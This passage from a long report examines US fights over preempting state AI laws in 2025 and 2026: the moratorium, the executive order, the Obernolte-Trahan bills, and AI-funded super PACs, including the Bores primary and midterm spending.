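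Federal lobbying reports show little about how the companies used their influence. OpenAI spent nearly as much on lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium, as in all of 2024. But that figure covers all of its lobbying, which may have included copyright, energy and government contracts. Companies must list the bills they lobbied on, but the budget bill also changed business taxes. A company that listed it may not have lobbied on AI laws, and if it did, the listing does not show which side it took.

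The totals also exclude advertising by both sides, including American Edge's. In June 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, ran a campaign in Massachusetts urging a congresswoman to oppose preemption.

A trade association's position also can't be assumed to be that of every member. Anthropic belonged to TechNet, which had asked for a moratorium, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called the ten-year version "far too blunt an instrument".

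### Replacing state rules or leaving a gap

New York's RAISE Act, one of the state laws at stake, requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Congress could replace that deadline with a national one of 15 days. New Yorkers would get slower reports, but a federal agency would receive them from developers everywhere. Congress could also bar states from setting a deadline without setting one itself, in which case developers might not have to report incidents to anyone.

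The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without creating federal rules to replace them. There are precedents for this, although Obsolete describes it as something Congress has never really done before. A 1994 law barred states from regulating truckers' prices, routes and services without creating federal rules on them, and a 1998 law barred states from taxing internet access. But Congress let states keep their safety rules for trucks, while the AI moratorium would have covered safety rules too.

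The case for a national rule is strongest when the rule concerns how companies build models. A developer can adjust a chatbot's age checks for users in Utah, but it can't sensibly train a different model for each state, so a state that regulates training is regulating for the whole country. Adam Thierer told Congress that California and New York should not dictate AI policy to everyone else (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). The idea of a moratorium seems to have come from his 2024 blog post for the R Street Institute, a think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. His argument is a good one, though that funding is a reason to check it carefully.

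Supporters of preemption also say that state laws conflict. Obsolete asked them for examples of laws that a company couldn't obey at the same time. One supporter replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI, which is inconvenient but not contradictory. Obsolete adds that companies usually follow the strictest rule that applies to them. This answers the claim about conflict but supports Thierer's main point, because the strictest state then sets the rule for the others.

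The cost of differences among state AI laws is hard to estimate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's economist expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Nearly all the savings would therefore disappear if state laws barely slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

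Counts of proposed bills can also mislead. In March 2025, OpenAI complained of 781 proposed state bills. CCIA later counted 1,134 for the whole year, but states enacted only 131 of them, or about 12 percent. Many of those would have required little of a developer of advanced models.

The case against overriding state AI laws before there is a federal law to replace them is that Congress may never pass one. California passed a data privacy law in 2018 despite warnings that privacy needed a national standard, and Wiener noted in 2024 that Congress still had not passed one. He accused companies of telling states to wait for federal rules while working to block those rules in Congress. In 2025, 38 states adopted AI laws, with no significant federal legislation to replace them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation*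 (2026).

Amodei thought a moratorium without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds", since neither the states nor Congress would be protecting the public. Even Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later became one of the moratorium's main House supporters, said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". Enacting the moratorium first would probably have made a federal standard less likely, because companies freed from state standards would have had less reason to accept a federal one.

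### What the White House did without Congress

In November 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. House leaders considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, another must-pass bill, but couldn't find enough support. The bill became law in December without it.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump acted on his own, issuing an executive order that required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and other agencies to consider putting conditions on their grants, according to PolicyRisk. States with "onerous" laws would also lose access to some of the money from the federal broadband programme that Cruz had tried to use.

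An executive order can't displace state laws by itself. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The White House implicitly agreed in March 2026, when it published a framework asking Congress to pass a preemption law. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reported that the framework would let states keep enforcing laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. But the framework also asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). A preemption law on those terms could leave no one responsible for much of the regulation of advanced models.

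Federal agencies looked for powers they might already have to override state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, including a law like Colorado's, where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. In 2025 the administration had suggested that the Federal Communications Commission might preempt some state rules, but Bullock, in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, doubted that a telecommunications law could reach that far.

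Colorado is the best evidence that executive pressure worked. Its 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's legislature had already postponed the act in 2025, before the executive order, so it might have weakened the law anyway.

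Other states kept legislating. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite CCIA's request for a veto, and Illinois legislators passed a safety bill for advanced models that requires outside audits. The White House also pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah to hold back on AI legislation, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

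The administration did not achieve the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had refused. By late November 2026, its lawsuits had not produced a ruling against any such law. But it made these laws riskier for states to pass, since a state could now face a federal lawsuit and lose broadband money. The executive order does better than the moratorium on reversibility, because a later president can revoke it in a day. It does worse on open contest, because Congress did not have to vote on it, and a state that gives up a law to avoid a lawsuit never gets a ruling on whether the threat was legally sound.

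### Bills that offer something in return

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws about how people use or sell AI products. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

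The draft borrowed heavily from state laws, including California's SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) closely compares the draft with these laws. Like SB 53, the draft gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. It also required large developers to hire licensed outside auditors every six months, which SB 53 does not require.

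A federal system could do things that states can't. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of the Illinois audits, in which companies would choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors would therefore compete by being lenient, and Illinois lacks the staff and expertise to stop them. The draft would have let a federal agency license auditors, set minimum standards and ban conflicts of interest. Bullock also argues that the country should start building this expertise now, because it may take years to develop and advanced AI could threaten national security within two years. His argument supports passing a federal law, but doesn't by itself support removing state laws.

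Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because courts might read its preemption clause broadly. No earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure what it covered. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum says a state chatbot law would probably survive if it governed how companies offer chatbots to the public, but might not if it required them to change how they train or test a model before release.

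Bullock suggested "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress would replace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports with federal rules on the same subjects. He thought most people who work on AI safety would then support the bill or stay neutral.

Other critics were less careful. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". This was exaggerated, as some of the claims against SB 1047 had been. Some child safety rules may have been at risk, but the draft expressly kept laws that apply to everyone and laws about the use of AI.

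Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in the three areas Bullock named, with explicit exceptions for the protection of minors and for rules on businesses that use AI. On November 19, after Democrats won control of the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would set a federal floor and leave more protective state laws in place.

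| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | None |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Similar laws with some exemptions, for five years, in states that took the new broadband money | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports and audits |
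| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Rules in the same three areas |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Rules less protective than the federal ones | A national minimum |

The 2026 bills do better than the moratorium on both tests it failed. Their sponsors published them as separate proposals and asked for criticism, and Trahan's revision suggests they listened to some of it. The June draft's three-year limit would also have forced Congress to reconsider, although three years is a long time if Bullock is right about how soon serious dangers could arrive.

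A floor would give companies much less than they asked for in 2025. Under Trahan's revision, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Lawyers would also argue over which law is more protective, for example when a state sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer kinds of incident. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July version, which would have displaced more state law than the revision.

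The full text of the revision had not appeared by the end of November. Londoño (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill the new Congress passes from January 2027. A Democratic House is unlikely to accept the preemption the White House wants, and the president may refuse a federal floor that leaves California's and New York's laws in force. Until one side gives way, companies must keep complying with state AI laws or persuade courts to strike them down.

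## Super PACs funded by AI companies and investors

Companies that can't get the laws they want from one Congress can try to influence who is elected to the next one. While Congress debated state AI laws, AI investors and executives set up super PACs for the 2026 midterms, and people who wanted stricter rules set up rival ones. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, the two sides together spent about $27 million on one candidate.

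### The model that crypto built

AI investors copied their method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, giving to allies and potential allies in both parties, and using the rest to punish candidates who oppose the rules the industry prefers. According to Fortune (2025), Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors.

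Backing likely winners is cheap and fairly safe. Most incumbents win, and an industry that supports candidates in both parties has allies whichever party controls Congress. Attack campaigns are meant to influence legislators beyond the ones they target. The AI industry's main network spent about $8 million against one House candidate in 2026. Doing the same in all 435 House districts would cost about $3.5 billion, which no industry group has. A $100 million fund could pay for only twelve such campaigns, but legislators don't know in advance who will be targeted, so all of them have some reason to be careful about opposing the industry.

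The fund can therefore influence legislators before spending most of its money, which gives its organisers a motive to announce the largest total they can. Both AI networks benefited from reports that made them look richer than they were.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC on August 15, 2025, and announced more than $100 million in backing. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, is also a strategist and spokesman for Fairshake. The group mostly passes its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each had received $20 million by early November 2026, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The network also includes a dark money group, Build American AI.

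The network is split by party, so it can send different messages to different voters. Koltai found that a Think Big ad praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while an American Mission ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior", and neither ad mentioned AI.

Leading the Future said in January that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS reported that the main super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million. The larger figure also covered the network's nonprofit and may have included money that donors had promised but not yet paid. By June 30, 2026, the super PAC had reported receiving $75.8 million, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

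Nearly all of that came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $12.5 million each, and from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, who together gave $50 million. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, put the donors' total above $125 million in a complaint filed in May, because it listed $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from each of its two founders. Those gifts can't all be separate if the total was $75.8 million, so the filings most likely show the same gifts twice, once under the firm's name and once under the founders' names. Koltai also gives $125 million as the total in November, which may repeat the error unless another large gift arrived after June.

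Other donors gave far less. The AI search company Perplexity gave the main super PAC $100,000. The investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000.

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would contribute $50 million in all, but they did not give the second half, which was due in early 2026. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public did not learn of this until September 30, when the *New York Times* published the message (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). By then, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, which attributed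 the Brockmans' change of plans to pressure from inside and outside the company.

### Is OpenAI behind it?

OpenAI says it has no part in Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), the company stated that it had never given to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations".

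Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* complicates this account by reporting that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the network, and that people in AI policy believe he picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. In May, Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his project's four funders. He later told Transformer that "the corporate funders all have a say".

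A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that no group in the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Vlasto and his co-leader make all the decisions. OpenAI said that the network's founders had consulted Lehane in 2025 but that he was no longer involved. No payment from OpenAI is publicly known, and Leamer may have used the company's name to mean Brockman. Even so, Leamer's remarks are hard to reconcile with the complete separation that OpenAI described.

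The network's positions have also changed along with OpenAI's. In 2025 the network spent $10 million on a campaign for federal preemption. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed an Illinois safety bill, and Build American AI endorsed it soon afterwards, although another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. OpenAI may have influence over the network, or both may have responded to the same change in public opinion.

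### Public First and the limits on Anthropic's gifts

The rival network's founders set it up to oppose Leading the Future, which had appeared a few months earlier. The network's parent is Public First Action, the nonprofit that ran the advertisement about Representative Gottheimer. Three super PACs are tied to it: Public First PAC, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. Former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart lead the network's Democratic and Republican arms, respectively.

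Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy, and that vast resources had gone to groups on the other side. The announcement mentioned no limit on how Public First Action could use the money. Reuters reported that Anthropic would spend it to back candidates, and many other outlets assumed the same.

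Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its first $20 million gift to influence federal elections, but disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Until then, as Transformer pointed out, Public First Action's network had looked like a match for Leading the Future, which probably attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted stricter rules. Anthropic was more open about a second $20 million gift in July. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

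The limit keeps Anthropic's own dollars out of campaigns, but they can still help pay for campaigns indirectly. For example, a nonprofit with $20 million in unrestricted money might plan to split it equally between public education and elections. If a donor gives it $10 million for education only, it can do all the education it had planned and spend its whole $20 million on elections. Tax law limits campaigning to a share of such a group's spending, so every extra dollar it spends on education also raises the amount it can spend on elections by almost a dollar.

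Some money from Anthropic's staff went directly into elections. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from the company's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of that. Anthropic also set up an ordinary PAC in April, which can accept up to $5,000 a year from each employee.

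But most of the network's election money came through Public First Action itself. Koltai reports that the nonprofit had given its three super PACs $24.3 million by early November, including $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy. If Public First Action respected Anthropic's limits, all of this money came from other donors. The group told Axios in June that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given only a quarter of the total at that point, and the group does not have to disclose who gave the rest.

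### Meta's committees

Meta set up its own committees, which focus on state politics. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that the company gave $20 million to a committee for California and $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project for the other states. Two offshoots followed: Forge the Future Project, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow. Meta and Google both fund another super PAC, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

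These gifts are the simplest to classify, because a company gave its own money to committees that can spend it on elections.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Can the recipient spend it on elections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Leading the Future | $50 million | Yes |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Yes |
| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 | Yes |
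| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | No |
| Dario Amodei | Public First PAC | $1 million | Yes |
| Unnamed donors | Public First Action | About $60 million by June 2026, by the group's own count | Partly |
| Meta | Its own two main committees | $65 million | Yes |

### The primary in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on reporting AI safety incidents. He then ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The district is heavily Democratic, so the June 23, 2026, primary would effectively decide the election. Leading the Future made him its first major target.

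Think Big began attacking Bores months before the vote. It had spent $1.1 million by February 19, when Jobs and Democracy entered the race with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $4.2 million against him and $5.5 million for him. Most of the money came in the last three weeks.

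Think Big mostly attacked Bores on issues other than AI, including his past work at Palantir, which supplies software to the federal immigration agency, ICE. The newsletter essay *The Influence Machine* quotes ads in which Think Big accused him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations". Bores sent the super PAC a cease-and-desist letter alleging that it had made false statements about his work. City & State (2026) reported that Think Big did not back down and put $326,000 into a new ad. *The Influence Machine* correctly notes that Palantir co-founder Lonsdale helped fund the same network, but his company's reported gift went to American Mission, which supports Republicans, not to Think Big.

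During a televised debate in June, three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores. In the first, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The other two supported him, one in a robotic voice, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune wrote that the attacks seemed to have helped Bores, because they let him present himself as the candidate who would regulate a technology that worries many voters.

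Published totals for the race differ because they count different groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $8 million against Bores from Leading the Future's network and $19 million for him from every super PAC that favours AI safety rules. Sledge's total of $21.3 million covers only the two national networks. If both sources used similar figures for spending against Bores, the Public First network spent about $13 million for him and other groups nearly $6 million.

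The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen created one of those other groups, You Can Push Back. Another, Dream NYC, began with a large gift from a single Anthropic employee. Citation Needed, a site run by the technology writer Molly White, gives another figure, $15.6 million, but this includes everything the Public First network had spent to support Democrats by early July, so it is too high for Bores alone.

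The identifiable money in the race came from OpenAI's president, a venture capital firm and its founders, a crypto investor, and individual employees of AI companies. Much of the rest came from donors whom Public First Action has not named. Calling the race a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic is inaccurate, because OpenAI says it gave nothing to any super PAC and Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its gift on elections.

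Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democratic assemblyman, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher was the favourite and had help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, who contributed $10 million. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so although Leading the Future had defeated the law's author, the seat went to another supporter of the law. On election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

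Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and finished within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). We can't tell from one race whether the money changed the result.

### Payments through two Delaware companies

On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission alleging that the super PACs Think Big and American Mission had hidden whom they paid. The complaint did not allege that they had hidden their donors.

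Think Big had reported spending $6.7 million, almost 97 percent of it on Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had reported spending $4.4 million, about 94 percent of it on Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website. The Campaign Legal Center found no clients for either company outside Leading the Future's network. Yet the super PACs reported paying Lantern for polling, research, television ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting, a range that a new company would be unlikely to provide by itself.

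The complaint covers more than $10.5 million in payments made through the end of April. The total has probably grown much larger since, because Leading the Future had given the two super PACs $40 million by November. It is unclear how much of that money went through the same companies.

A political committee normally has to report whom it pays, but not whom its contractors pay in turn. The FEC set out this rule in 1983 for a contractor that was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Later decisions were stricter when a contractor existed mainly to pass money on. In one case, a Senate candidate in Louisiana had paid a phone-bank company through his advertising firm to keep the company's name out of his reports, because it had links to the white supremacist David Duke.

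Hiding payments can matter even when the donors are public, because a consultant shared by a super PAC and a candidate can be a sign of illegal coordination. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests a less serious motive. Consultants usually work for one party, and may not want their usual clients to know that they also work for a network that supports both parties or opposes strict AI rules.

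The super PACs could defend themselves with an argument that three commissioners made in 2022, when they voted to dismiss a similar complaint against Donald Trump's 2020 campaign committee. They said a committee must name the final recipient only if the company it pays merely passes the money on. Think Big could say that Lantern managed the work and hired specialists. Nobody outside the network can check this without seeing the companies' contracts and accounts.

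An FEC investigation could obtain those records, but the commission had too few members to open one before the midterms, and the allegation remains unproved. Even a full commission might not have acted. Party divisions had already blocked almost 30 investigations of Trump's campaign that the agency's lawyers recommended, according to ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit*. If new members arrive in December, any one of the four commissioners could still block the case.

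### Which network was more open?

Leading the Future's network largely passes the disclosure test on the sources of its election money. Someone who looked up the funding behind a Think Big ad would find Leading the Future, and then its donors, the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz.

The Public First network's donors are harder to trace. Someone who looked up who paid for a Jobs and Democracy ad for Bores would mostly find Public First Action, and could not trace that money any further. A much smaller share came from Public First PAC, whose named donors include Amodei. Anthropic's announcements don't help identify the other donors, because they describe money that Public First Action could not use on the ad. People who want stricter rules for AI companies would surely object if Leading the Future had paid for the attacks on Bores with $10 million from donors it refused to name, even though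 they might see no harm in Public First Action's secrecy.

The exception for donors who face real danger might cover some employees of AI companies. However, the seven OpenAI employees who funded Guardrails Alliance gave openly, even though they were opposing their own company's president.

Leading the Future's side did worse outside its official ads. Build American AI paid social media influencers to promote the American AI industry and present Chinese AI as a threat. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says the influencers did not disclose the payments. The agency that ran the campaign said it reported directly to Vlasto. Build American AI later admitted one of its contractors ran several anonymous accounts on X. This clearly fails the test, because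 people could not tell that they were reading paid advocacy.

Someone on the other side seems to have done something similar. According to The Verge Today, Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted in favour of Bores, along with evidence connecting them to the super PAC You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. If the connection is real, the same verdict applies, though to Larsen's group and not to Public First.

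Meta's name appears in the filings of the committees it funds, so a careful reader can trace the money, but voters cannot tell from the names "Forge the Future Project" and "Making Our Tomorrow" that Meta funds them.

### A few donors and a divided public

Neither network has shown that it has a broad base of donors. Two sources supplied about 99 percent of the money Leading the Future had reported by June. Public First Action may have more donors, but it has not shown this. Even the direct gifts to Bores from AI workers were not small. Transformer counted 56 contributions from Anthropic employees totaling $186,000, an average of about $3,300 each, which is close to the legal maximum for a single election.

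Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that spending by so few people drowns out everyone else. It criticizes both Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders, and its argument would apply equally to Bloomberg, who put more into the Manhattan race than Leading the Future did.

The networks differ in how much public support their positions have. Anthropic cited polling in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and an NBC News poll in March found that 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so Public First's general aim is closer to majority opinion. But voters who want more regulation have not endorsed any particular bill, and they may not care very much about the issue. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th.

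Leading the Future looks weaker on proportion because it has very few donors and a less popular cause. The group says it wants a national framework, and it told The New Republic that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" (*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). Many voters might support such a framework if a pollster described it fairly. The imbalance is a reason to look more closely at how the network campaigned.

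### Was Bores punished for his bill?

Under the fourth test, the attacks on Bores come close to punishment if they were mainly meant to frighten other legislators and if voters never got to judge their sponsors' real complaint about him.

There is good evidence that the spending was at least partly meant as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work on policy at Google, told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". He took Leading the Future's signal to be that legislators who push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become targets. Think Big's ads fit this interpretation. They were about deportations, though its donors could have paid for ads about the RAISE Act if they had wanted Manhattan's voters to reject it. Leading the Future also endorsed the act after spending millions of dollars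 against its author.

That endorsement could also have a more innocent explanation, which is that the network changed its mind about the law but still thought Bores would push for worse laws in Congress. Democratic primary voters were also always likely to care more about ICE than about incident reports. No public document shows the network's leaders saying they meant to scare anyone. Jobs and Democracy called the attacks retaliation, but it was running ads for Bores at the time.

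Voters also heard the complaint. Bores talked about it constantly, his supporters spent more than twice as much as his opponents, and reporters covered the race as a fight over AI. This made the attack on him less serious than it would have been against a little-known state legislator with no rich allies. Such a legislator would have good reason to take the warning seriously, and might quietly drop a bill without any ad running.

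The Public First network had spent nearly $21 million by early July, according to Citation Needed, but only $98,000 of it went to opposing candidates, all Republicans. Leading the Future's network had spent $8 million opposing candidates, about a third of its total. If Public First had spent $8 million on ads about crime to defeat a sponsor of the moratorium on state AI laws, it would deserve the same suspicion.

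Kovacevich describes the group's own signal as a promise to support legislators who lead on AI regulation. That promise doesn't punish anyone, so it passes this test. But it can still make candidates dependent on a few funders, which is Lessig's concern, and voters in Manhattan could not find out who most of those funders were.

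## Whether political money changes results and policy

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent about $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. About $50 million of it helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. The total excludes elections for state office, where super PACs on both sides of the AI debate also spent money (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

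Political spending can change policy by electing candidates, getting donors into meetings with officials, frightening legislators, or changing which issues politicians talk about. Election results give direct evidence only of the first effect. A donor whose candidates all lose may still have gained access to the winners or scared them.

### Where the AI money went

Most of the money went into primaries. Sledge found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on them, more than two-fifths of it on the race over Alex Bores in New York. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections of any kind by October 26.

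The network could have afforded more. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it still had over $20 million in mid-October, although it had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Dayen (2026) suggests in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that the industry's donors held back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped them.

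Leading the Future's largest bet in a competitive general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including spending on her primary runoff.

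White's article covers twelve competitive races that had a winner by the morning after the election. AI groups spent money in nine of them. The table leaves out what cryptocurrency groups spent in the same races.

| Race | AI money on the losing side | AI money on the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers | |
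| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in his primary | |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | |
| Colorado 8th District | | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel, in his primary, and $600,000 against Gabe Evans |
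| Nebraska Senate | | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in his primary |

About $7.6 million of this money backed the losing side and $2.5 million the winning side. All the money on the winning side came from groups that favour stricter AI rules, but party explains the results more simply than support for regulation does. Republicans ran in all nine races and lost eight. One of the losing Republicans, Marques, had received his AI money from the Public First network, which wants stricter rules. National Journal's *The problem with analyzing a tsunami election* (2026) cautions that the results repudiated President Trump and his party but don't necessarily show what else voters wanted.

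### Why a win rate misleads

Political groups like to publish the share of their candidates who won. The crypto network Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had backed losers.

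A group can achieve a high win rate by backing mostly safe candidates. Suppose it backs 80 candidates who are certain to win and 10 in close races, and all 10 lose. Its win rate is still 89 percent, although its money may not have changed any result.

White also sorted all 171 contests in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent money. Safe races made up 61 percent of the contests but received only 18 percent of the money, while competitive races made up 26 percent and received 72 percent of the money. These shares combine both industries, and crypto groups supplied more than two-thirds of the money, including $64 million for one Senate race in Ohio. White's competitive category also includes close primaries. For both reasons, the 72 percent share can be much larger than the 5 percent that Sledge found for AI money in contested general elections.

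Counting dollars instead of races keeps small sums spent on likely winners from inflating a donor's success rate, but it doesn't measure influence either. Donors often spend the most on candidates who are in trouble, so when a well-funded candidate loses, the money may not have helped or the race may already have been going badly. To measure the money's effect, researchers have to estimate how the candidate would have done without it.

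Groups may also spend on safe candidates for reasons other than winning the seat. White thinks the money buys or rewards loyalty. Crypto groups spent about $1 million on each of three House Democrats who were likely to win anyway, and all three had voted for the industry's two main bills. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin treat this as a sign that the network had strayed from its original mission. It could also have been an attempt to get a hearing from a legislator who would be in the next Congress anyway.

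### What the spenders claimed

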